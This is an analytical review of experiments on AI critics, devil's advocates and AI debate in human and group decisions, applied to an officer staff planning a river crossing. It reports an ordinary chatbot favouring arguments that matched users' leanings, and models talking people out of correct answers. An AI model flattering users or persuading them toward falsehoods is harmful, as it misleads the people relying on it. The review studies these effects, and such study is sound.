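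Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but all three recommendation groups accepted a theme on less evidence than the control group did. Their thresholds were lower by 0.19 with a plain recommendation, 0.21 with the exploration tools and 0.34 with an explanation. In the group without recommendations, the threshold was 0.09 lower, which was not a significant difference. People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their thresholds were no more stable. Expertise may therefore not stop an experienced staff from accepting weaker evidence when it is given recommendations.

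This supports holding back recommendations, but less firmly than it first appears. The estimated fall without a recommendation was about half the fall with a plain one, and each estimate had a standard error of 0.06, so the real gap between these two designs could be small. People without AI were also very cautious on this task, so the recommendations may have corrected some excess caution. Whether a lower threshold is harmful depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For a river crossing, approving a plan that will fail is usually much worse than spending another hour on a sound one.

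People took 48.5 seconds per decision with the design that made no recommendations, compared with 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports that the earlier test of hypothesis-driven support found no extra decision time, so the delay may depend on the task and the interface.

### Hearing both sides

A devil's advocate gives only one side of the argument, and several recent experiments suggest that people judge better when they hear both. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry that they could not solve themselves. Each person saw eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each was correct. The five groups of 25 people differed in the explanation that came with each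 answer.

An explanation that argued only for the answer made people more likely to accept it, whether or not it was correct. The published figures imply that people accepted about 58 per cent of the wrong answers with this explanation, compared with 47 per cent when they saw arguments both for and against. The two-sided explanation was the most balanced of the five, but people who saw it were right only 60.4 per cent of the time, the same as people who saw the model's full reasoning. Because the groups were small, the ranking of the explanations could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

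Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested a stronger form of two-sided argument, in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers to questions about little-known science and technology and a person then chose between the answers. Accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent after it. In the comparison condition, people questioned a single model that argued for one assigned answer, and their accuracy did not improve (51.3 per cent before, 48.8 per cent after). The debate group started lower and so had more room to improve, but it also finished higher.

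The single model is a poor proxy for an ordinary recommender because it argued for the wrong answer as readily as the right one. In that respect it is much more like a devil's advocate.

An earlier experiment of this kind measured calibration directly with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between how confident people are and whether they are right. Lower is better, and always saying "50 per cent" scores 0.25. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people's scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after a debate but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after hearing one AI adviser, which is worse than if they had said "50 per cent" every time.

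These results suggest that a staff should pair a model that attacks the northern crossing with another that defends it. An officer could reply that the staff already defends the plan, having written it. That is a fair point about officers who know the ground, unlike the people in these experiments, who knew little about the subjects. It is weaker when the plan depends on something outside the staff's expertise, such as whether a particular bridge can carry a given tank.

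A staff would have to ask the model explicitly for both sides. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,500 people in which an ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's initial leaning. The model may also argue the other side badly. The review *Who Does What?* (2026) cites a study in which contrasting explanations reduced over-reliance, but the model often struggled to produce accurate counterarguments.

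### Trust without feedback

People can learn how reliable an adviser is if they find out when it was right, but war planners rarely find out. The enemy may never test the part of the plan that the model criticised, and a staff that drops a plan will never know whether it would have worked.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this problem. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, always wrong or, in some versions, right half the time. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer.

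The fifth conversation is a good test of a critic because the model was instructed to disagree. Participants did not know about this instruction. They knew only that the adviser might not always be correct.

The third experiment, with 420 students, was the most demanding. For the last question, Jones and colleagues chose one that each participant had answered correctly and with high confidence (95 per cent on average). The adviser argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often it persuaded participants to give up the right answer.

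| Adviser's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right four times | 67% | 38% |
| Wrong four times | 21% | 48% |

Feedback made people far more wary of the adviser that had been wrong. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference, and an adviser that had been wrong every time still talked nearly half of the students out of a correct answer. In the earlier experiments, which used questions people were unsure about, the adviser persuaded them about nine times in ten when they got no feedback, whatever its record.

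Feedback also had a drawback. Two-thirds of the students who had seen the adviser get four questions right accepted its wrong answer on the fifth. Feedback had shown them how accurate the adviser had been, but it did not help them recognise a bad argument. Staff who had seen a model be right about fuel and road speeds for a week could likewise accept a false objection from it to a good plan.

Human advisers gained much less from a good record than the model did. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and gave everyone feedback, the model succeeded in the last conversation 90 per cent of the time after four correct answers and 55 per cent of the time after a mixed record. Human advisers succeeded 51 and 45 per cent of the time, respectively, which is not a significant difference.

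The students did not always act on their opinions of the adviser. In the second experiment, where they received no feedback, they rated the always-wrong adviser as mistaken more often than the always-right one, but followed both equally. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that trust and reliance can differ because people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. A survey of officers' trust in a critic could therefore look reassuring even if the officers were giving in to the critic's bad objections.

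Knowledge gave people some protection against false arguments. When Jones and colleagues combined the experiments, they found that if people had been 90 per cent confident in the opposite answer, models were about 17 percentage points more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. At 50 per cent confidence, this advantage almost disappeared. Officers will therefore be worst at spotting a bad objection on the subjects they know least about, which are also the subjects on which students at the Marine Corps college turned to their language model most readily.

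Advice that persuades people in a quiz may not persuade them when their decisions have consequences. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that people rated advice from a language model well above advice from a human, but neither changed their behaviour when money was at stake. An officer responsible for a battalion has much more at stake than a student and may be harder to persuade.

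The staff can check some of the model's objections quickly. For example, the brigade can call the division and find out within minutes whether the model was right about the bridging. The staff can track how often the model is right about such objections, as long as they don't treat a good record on bridging as evidence that it understands the enemy.

### The value of an objection and of silence

A staff can misread a critic's warnings even when it knows the critic's record. Suppose that 30 of 100 draft plans contain a fatal flaw. A critic flags 80 per cent of the flawed plans and 40 per cent of the sound ones.

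| | Critic objects | Critic is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal flaw | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Sound | 28 | 42 | 70 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

The staff should put the chance of a fatal flaw at 30 per cent before hearing from the critic. The chance rises to about 46 per cent (24 in 52) if the critic objects and falls to 12.5 per cent (6 in 48) if it does not. A critic told always to object would leave the chance at 30 per cent, so the staff could learn only from the content of its objections, as with an assigned human critic.

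A staff that wants objections worth acting on should reduce the critic's false alarms first, while one that wants to rely on its silence should reduce missed flaws. If the critic wrongly flagged only 20 per cent of the sound plans, an objection would raise the chance of a flaw to 63 per cent. If it instead caught every flaw but still flagged 40 per cent of the sound plans, an objection would raise the chance to only 52 per cent, but silence would mean that the plan was sound.

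False reassurance occurs when a staff treats the critic's silence, or a set of objections it has answered, as proof that the plan is sound. With the critic in the table, one in eight of the plans that passed without an objection would still fail. A critic that always objects can also give false reassurance, because a brigade that answers all six objections may feel it has dealt with everything even if the model never raised the real flaw.

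The investment study shows signs of this. Some participants took ExtendAI's feedback as confirmation, and one said he had been looking for sentences that supported his strategy. Another warned that if the assistant confirmed his thinking, "then I will be overconfident".

Being asked questions can have a similar effect. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as buying a car or renting a flat. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Two of the three answers each person received broke a requirement stated in the task.

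People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing the result, compared with 81 seconds in the other group. They accepted 52 per cent of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39 per cent in the other group. They accepted 60 per cent of the faults in parts of the decision that the assistant had asked about, but 43 per cent of those elsewhere. The two groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed the change in behaviour.

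The assistant asked about preferences rather than criticising a plan, and it tailored its answers to what people said, which may explain part of the effect. The same thing could still happen at the river. A model might ask whether the staff prefers to bring up the bridging by the main road or the forest track. If the officers chose the track, they could easily feel that the bridging was settled, even though nobody had confirmed that it was coming.

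Objection fatigue is the opposite danger, in which people receive so many poor objections that they stop reading them. Of the 52 objections in the table, 28 concern sound plans. The chance that a staff's first three objections will all concern sound plans is about 16 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for a critic that always objects. If the officers then investigate only half of the objections they receive, they can expect to catch 12 of the flawed plans instead of 24, even if they make no mistakes in those investigations.

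None of these experiments lasted long enough to show how a staff would treat a critic after several weeks. People were already reluctant to keep using Ma and colleagues' devil's advocate after about 20 minutes, which is an early warning. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a study of groups, hypothesizes a cycle in which too much challenge overloads people and they use the critic less.

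One remedy is to object only when people seem too trusting. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports a test of a small language model that gave a counterargument when a person's trust was high and a supporting argument when it was low. Over-reliance at high trust was 42.4 per cent among the 30 people who received these arguments and 56.4 per cent among the 30 in a control group. Under-reliance at low trust was 44.4 per cent, compared with 65.1 per cent in the control group. This system reduced both kinds of error, whereas Ma and colleagues' devil's advocate reduced one and increased the other.

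However, the system responded to how much people trusted the model, regardless of whether that trust was warranted. With a very reliable model, raising doubts whenever trust is high would often push people away from a correct answer.

### The cost of withholding a recommendation

The most serious objection to using a model only as a critic is that its own answer may be better than the person's. A participant who copied Ma and colleagues' strong classifier on every item would have got 18 of 20 right, compared with about 16 for someone working alone and 13 for someone copying the weak classifier. The case for withholding a recommendation therefore depends partly on the model being no better than the people it advises, which will be true less often as models improve. On the difficult factual questions in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people helped by a language model did worse than the model alone.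 The Nellis trial, despite its flaws, also supports the objection.

The calculation above adds to this objection. Suppose that models become so good at planning that only two plans in 100 contain a fatal flaw, while the critic stays the same. A plan that the critic flagged would then have about a 4 per cent chance of containing a fatal flaw, compared with 2 per cent for any plan, and the staff would work through some 24 false alarms for every real flaw found. The critic therefore has to improve along with the plans to remain worth the staff's time.

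But a staff can use a better recommender to advantage only if it knows that the recommender is better. Ma and colleagues told their participants how accurate the classifier was. Nobody can give such a figure for a model's choice of crossing site, and the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments could not judge accuracy without feedback. General progress in models is not a reliable substitute for a record on the task itself. When Baig and colleagues asked leading models to choose between research proposals, most scored close to chance.

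Ma and colleagues suggest having the AI make a recommendation when it is confident and analyse the options when it is not. This would work well for a classifier that produces reliable probabilities. It is harder with large language models because, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, they do not express uncertainty reliably and tend to sound confident by default.

A staff can instead choose when to read the recommendation. The officers would write their own plan, answer the model's objections to it, and only then read the plan the model would have chosen. This would take longer, but they would still get the model's answer and would have their own opinion to compare it with. The staff has little reason to wait where it can test the model against known results, as with fuel consumption or the length of a column on a road. It has no such results for the choice between the northern and southern crossings,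 so the brigade should write its own plan first.

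## Experiments with a machine dissenter in groups and hierarchies

Most participants in those experiments decided alone, while a staff decides in a group whose members hold different ranks. A group may need a critic more than an individual does. Chiang, Lu and colleagues had earlier found that groups over-relied on AI recommendations more than individuals did. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), they tested whether a language model could correct this by arguing against the recommendation or against the group.

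### A critic of the AI and a critic of the group

The experiment had 350 participants in 120 groups. Each group started with three members, though some lost one. Each group considered eight criminal defendants from a real dataset and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. Members first made their own predictions from a short profile that included age, race and criminal record. They then saw the prediction of an AI called RiskComp, discussed the case in a text chat and predicted again. The majority's final prediction counted as the group's.

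Chiang and colleagues had deliberately trained RiskComp on biased data, leaving out Black defendants with fewer than ten previous adult offences. In the pool of cases for the experiment, its predictions were correct for 37.5 per cent of such defendants and 62.5 per cent of the others. A group that always copied it could expect to get 4.5 of its eight cases right. But participants had just seen RiskComp get six of eight practice cases right, none of which involved the omitted kind of defendant. They therefore had good reason to trust it more than its accuracy in the experiment justified. A military staff might similarly trust a model that had done well in exercises on open ground and then use it to plan a battle in a city.

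Twenty-four groups had no critic. The rest worked with one of four versions of a devil's advocate that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Two versions argued against RiskComp's prediction, and two argued against the opinion most of the group had started with. In each pair, one version posted only three short objections at the start, while the other took part throughout.

The interactive versions processed each message in three steps:

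1. Classify the intent of the message as analysis of the case, a question to a colleague, or neither. Stay silent unless it is analysis.
2. Classify the writer's stance. Stay silent unless it agrees with the prediction under attack.
3. Object to the writer's reasoning in one or two sentences, taking the whole discussion into account.

Suppose the brigade at the river used the version that attacks the majority. The machine would object when an officer wrote that the northern roads were better, perhaps on the grounds that good roads are no use until the bridging arrives. It would not reply to an officer who asked when the moon sets, or to one who argued for the southern site. A lone dissenter would therefore never have to answer the machine, and would get some help from it whenever a colleague defended the north.

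Only the interactive critic of RiskComp significantly raised accuracy, by 0.135 standard deviations (p = 0.047). This measure compares each group with the others that judged the same case. For a decision that is either right or wrong, one standard deviation is at most about 50 percentage points, so the gain was no more than about seven percentage points, or one extra correct decision in 15.

Challenging the majority had no significant effect. But when the majority's first opinion matched RiskComp's, both kinds of critic argued for the same answer, so any real difference between them must have come from the other cases or from how they framed their objections. Objections to RiskComp could be about bias in the software, so nobody in the group had to admit a mistake. Chiang and colleagues suggest that challenging the majority may have lowered people's confidence and made them less willing to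 talk. Discussions with the interactive critic were indeed shorter when it challenged the majority than when it challenged RiskComp.

Which result applies to a staff depends on who wrote the plan. If a model wrote it, as in the Nellis trial, officers can drop it without embarrassment. The officers came up with the brigade's northern crossing themselves, so the critic that argued against the majority is the closer comparison.

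### One significant result among four

Chiang and colleagues compared four critics with the groups that had none, and reported no correction for multiple comparisons. If no critic had any effect, the chance that at least one of four independent tests would reach p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. The real chance is somewhat lower because the four tests shared a control group. However, the researchers also tested each critic's effect on reliance when RiskComp was right and when it was wrong, for 12 comparisons in all. A standard correction for just the four accuracy tests would require p < 0.0125, and the p-value of 0.047 is well above that.

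The estimated benefit was 0.135, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.269, so the data are compatible with almost no benefit and with one about twice the estimate. Even if the true effect were 0.135, a second experiment of the same size would produce a significant result only about half the time.

The null result for challenging the majority is also weak, because only 17 groups had the interactive version of that critic. When Chiang and colleagues compared the two targets directly, challenging the AI did better, but not significantly (p = 0.064). The experiment provides too little evidence for a staff to avoid challenging its own majority, but it is a reason to test both targets again.

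The experiment also gives little evidence that the critic taught groups when to distrust the AI. None of the four versions of the critic significantly reduced reliance on RiskComp's wrong predictions. The interactive critic's gain came mostly from ordinary cases rather than from the defendants for whom RiskComp's predictions were least accurate. Chiang and colleagues note that they gave the critic RiskComp's predictions but no information about the gaps in RiskComp's training. A staff that knows its planning model misreads maps could include that in the critic's instructions.

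### Lower ratings for colleagues

The groups with the interactive critic of RiskComp were the most accurate, but their members rated their own performance lowest, at 4.11 out of 5. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.82, compared with 4.41 in groups without a critic. Yet participants rated the interactive critics higher in quality than those that fell silent, so they seem to have blamed the arguments on one another more than on the machine.

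The gain in accuracy may have been luck, in which case the critic only made colleagues think less of one another. The evidence for that harm is stronger than the evidence for the gain, since the differences in how useful people found their teammates were significant at p < 0.001. If the gain was real, a commander who asked the staff whether the critic had helped would get a misleading answer.

The chat logs show why people lost patience with the critic. Some groups said its questions were interesting, but its messages were repetitive and some of its questions were about facts that were not in the profiles. Its replies sometimes arrived after the conversation had moved on. One participant proposed to "let the devil dance by its own". When another was asked to consider that a defendant's current charge was minor, the participant answered that the defendant had 19 previous crimes and there was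 "no time to rethink". A newer model would probably be less repetitive, but it could still annoy people who have already made up their minds.

### Dissent combined with other help

A larger experiment with a newer model gives better evidence that a machine can improve a group's decision, but not that the improvement comes from the machine's dissent. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. As in the human experiment by Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, members had to pool their facts to identify the best candidate. In this experiment, each member's facts favoured a different candidate.

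In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat without knowing any facts about the candidates. After each new message, it rated three possible interventions for helpfulness from 0 to 100, and made the highest-rated one if its score was above 70. It could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member to contribute, or play devil's advocate when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast.

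All three members chose the right candidate in 32.6 per cent of groups without the model and 56.5 per cent of groups with it. The result was the same whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. With both versions combined, the difference was significant at p = 0.009, which is much stronger evidence than the result for RiskComp's critic.

Every group with the model could receive all three kinds of help, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of dissent from that of a good summary. In addition, a group counted as successful only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with the model were more likely to vote unanimously. Part of the gain may therefore have come from persuading the last member of groups that already had a correct majority.

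Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, tested GPT-4o as a facilitator without instructing it to dissent. They had 281 groups of five choose a host city for a sporting event. In 70 of the groups, GPT-4o urged everyone to share what they knew and kept track of the pros and cons. Those groups shared more information but did not make significantly better decisions.

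Dissent alone may not explain the difference in results, because the experiments also differed in the model, the timing of its messages and the size of the groups. It may matter more that Alsobay and colleagues gave every member facts that favoured the same wrong city, since experiments on human groups had already shown that groups rarely recover from a shared mistake. A brigade whose officers all like the northern site resembles Alsobay's groups more than the ones whose members began with different favourites.

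### Three seniors and one junior

Unlike these experiments, *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave some group members power over another. It placed 96 Korean adults in 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior", and the chat showed these titles beside every message. The seniors would decide together whether the junior received a bonus. The seniors had instructions to protect the company's stability and the junior had instructions to favour bold choices, so the junior usually began in a minority of one.

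Each group spent 20 minutes choosing an employee to promote and another 20 choosing a contractor. It did one task without AI and the other with a program based on GPT-4o, which questioned the emerging consensus about every eight messages. In 12 groups, the program wrote all the objections it posted. In the other 12, the junior member could also send the program private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own.

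*Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) had proposed this relay so that a group would judge a dissenting view without knowing whose it was. The program's own objections helped hide the junior's dissent. If the program had passed on only the junior's views, any objection would have revealed that someone in the group disagreed. The seniors did not know the private channel existed.

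The table shows how juniors rated their experience on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Junior's rating | No AI | Machine's own objections | Objections and relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable expressing opinions | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Had influence on the outcome | 3.54 | 4.08 | 2.42 |
| Satisfied with the outcome | 3.83 | 5.08 | 3.25 |

When the machine wrote its own objections, juniors were more satisfied and felt less marginalised, and some people said the atmosphere became more open. But juniors did not feel safer. With the relay, they felt less safe and less influential than with no AI. Seniors' ratings changed little.

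The evidence that the relay raised participation is thin, although Lee and colleagues conclude that it did. Juniors sent about 15 messages with or without it. They typed more with it, an average of 709 characters compared with 578, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Seniors in the same groups also typed more, so the relay may not have given juniors a larger share of the discussion.

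The tasks had no correct answer, so the experiment could not show whether either design improved decisions. About 80 per cent of the groups' final choices matched the seniors' preference, so most of the juniors who were pleased with the machine's objections still did not get the choice they wanted.

### The same juniors in two papers

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* reports an experiment with 48 people in 12 groups that used only the machine's own objections. These people appear to be half of the 96 in the later paper. Both papers report the same average safety ratings with the AI present, 6.17 for seniors and 4.08 for juniors, and the same standard deviations. Nearly the same interview remarks also appear in both, under different participant numbers. The two papers should count as one experiment, so the gain in satisfaction has not been independently replicated.

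The overlap helps in interpreting the table, which compares each design with all 24 juniors working without AI. In the earlier paper, the 12 juniors had an average safety rating of 3.67 without AI. If they are half of the 24, the other 12, who used the relay, must have averaged about 4.83. The first group's rating rose from 3.67 to 4.08 with AI, which was not a significant change, while the relay group's fell from about 4.83 to 3.17. The relay therefore looks more harmful than it does in the table, although 12 people is a very small group.

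One explanation for that harm also looks weaker. Lee and colleagues illustrate juniors' frustration with the relay by quoting a junior who saw no point in using the AI if the outcome stayed the same. But an almost identical remark appears in the earlier paper, whose participants had no relay. Some juniors may simply have been frustrated that the seniors kept winning.

### How a machine can support or bury a human objection

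A machine's objection can make dissent seem normal, as a human ally's can. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that in Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments, one ally who gave the correct answer cut conformity to a wrong majority from about 32 per cent to 5.5 per cent. An AI ally may have a similar effect. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports that a single dissenter in a panel of AI advisers made people less likely to conform and encouraged them to reconsider. One of the juniors who worked with the machine similarly said, "I felt like I wasn't the only one who stood out".

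Juniors averaged 13.5 messages when the machine wrote its own objections, compared with 15 when there was no AI. They might have been expected to say more if the machine had encouraged them to dissent. They may have disagreed more often within those fewer messages, or they may have left the disagreeing to the machine. At the river, an engineer captain who knows that nobody has confirmed the bridging might stay quiet because the model has already produced objections to the northern site. If those objections are only about enemy artillery, the staff would not learn that the bridging is unconfirmed.

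The relay creates a different problem, because it lets a group dismiss a person's view as the machine's. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior told Lee and colleagues. Seniors who ignored an objection that the program had written itself were not rejecting any member's opinion, but when they ignored a relayed one, the junior saw them reject hers and could not defend it without identifying herself. The relay also hid that someone sincerely held the view, and sincerity is part of what makes human dissent effective.

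The program was also awkward to use. Juniors had to follow the discussion, decide what to tell the program and then wait for its next turn. One found the rewording too formal. Another asked who would be responsible if a message from the AI changed the decision.

In a small staff, a relay may also have to remove the evidence that makes an objection convincing in order to hide who raised it. Suppose the captain has telephoned the neighbouring division and learned that nobody there has approved the request for bridging. If the model posts only "Is the bridging certain?", another officer can dismiss the question by answering that the request is in the annex. If it mentions the telephone call, everyone will know who made it. The relay would therefore protect the captain less when she knew something the staff needed to hear than when she had only a vague doubt.

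Lee and colleagues suggest requiring a short response from each member or a checklist before the group finalizes its decision, so that groups don't ignore a machine's objections. They did not test either. Both would take time, but a required answer about the bridging might at least prompt someone to check whether the division had replied.

### Real rank and the commander's plan

The juniors in this experiment had little to lose. They could earn a bonus of 5,000 won, a quarter of a senior's payment, and in the end everyone received the same amount. An officer who embarrasses a commander may feel the effects for years. This could make a relay more valuable, and Lee and colleagues think it might still be useful where open dissent brings severe punishment. But it would also make discovery more harmful. A headquarters could not easily keep a private channel secret, and once officers knew about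 it, they might wonder who had written every machine objection.

Officers also know one another, whereas the participants in all of these experiments were strangers. If the staff knows that the engineer captain is careful, her warning carries more weight than the same warning from a program. But if everyone knows that she and the operations officer always disagree and has stopped listening to them, a machine's objection could be more useful. These experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.

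A staff college could study this using real ranks and a planning problem with a known right answer. In each planning group, only the most junior officer would be told that the division had not approved the bridging. Some groups would have no AI, some would have a model that raised its own objections, and some would have both this model and a relay. The researchers would record whether the news reached the commander and whether the plan changed. These outcomes matter more than how satisfied the junior officer felt.

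The commander's role is harder to reproduce. RiskComp's users decided by majority vote, but a commander can overrule everyone. At the river, the commander liked the northern site from the start, so a critic of the majority would in practice be criticising the commander. That could make the staff even more defensive than the groups that Chiang and colleagues studied. A commander who is attached to the plan can also stop using the critic. But one who wants the criticism can order the staff to answer it, which no participant in these experiments could do.

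The choice between private and public criticism matters more when one person owns the plan. In the hiring experiment, private and group-wide messages led to equally good decisions, but participants rated the group-wide version higher. Córdova and colleagues quote people who disliked that the model told each member something different. A private objection would let the commander change the plan without seeming to lose an argument. But the engineer captain would not see it, so it could not encourage her to mention the bridging.
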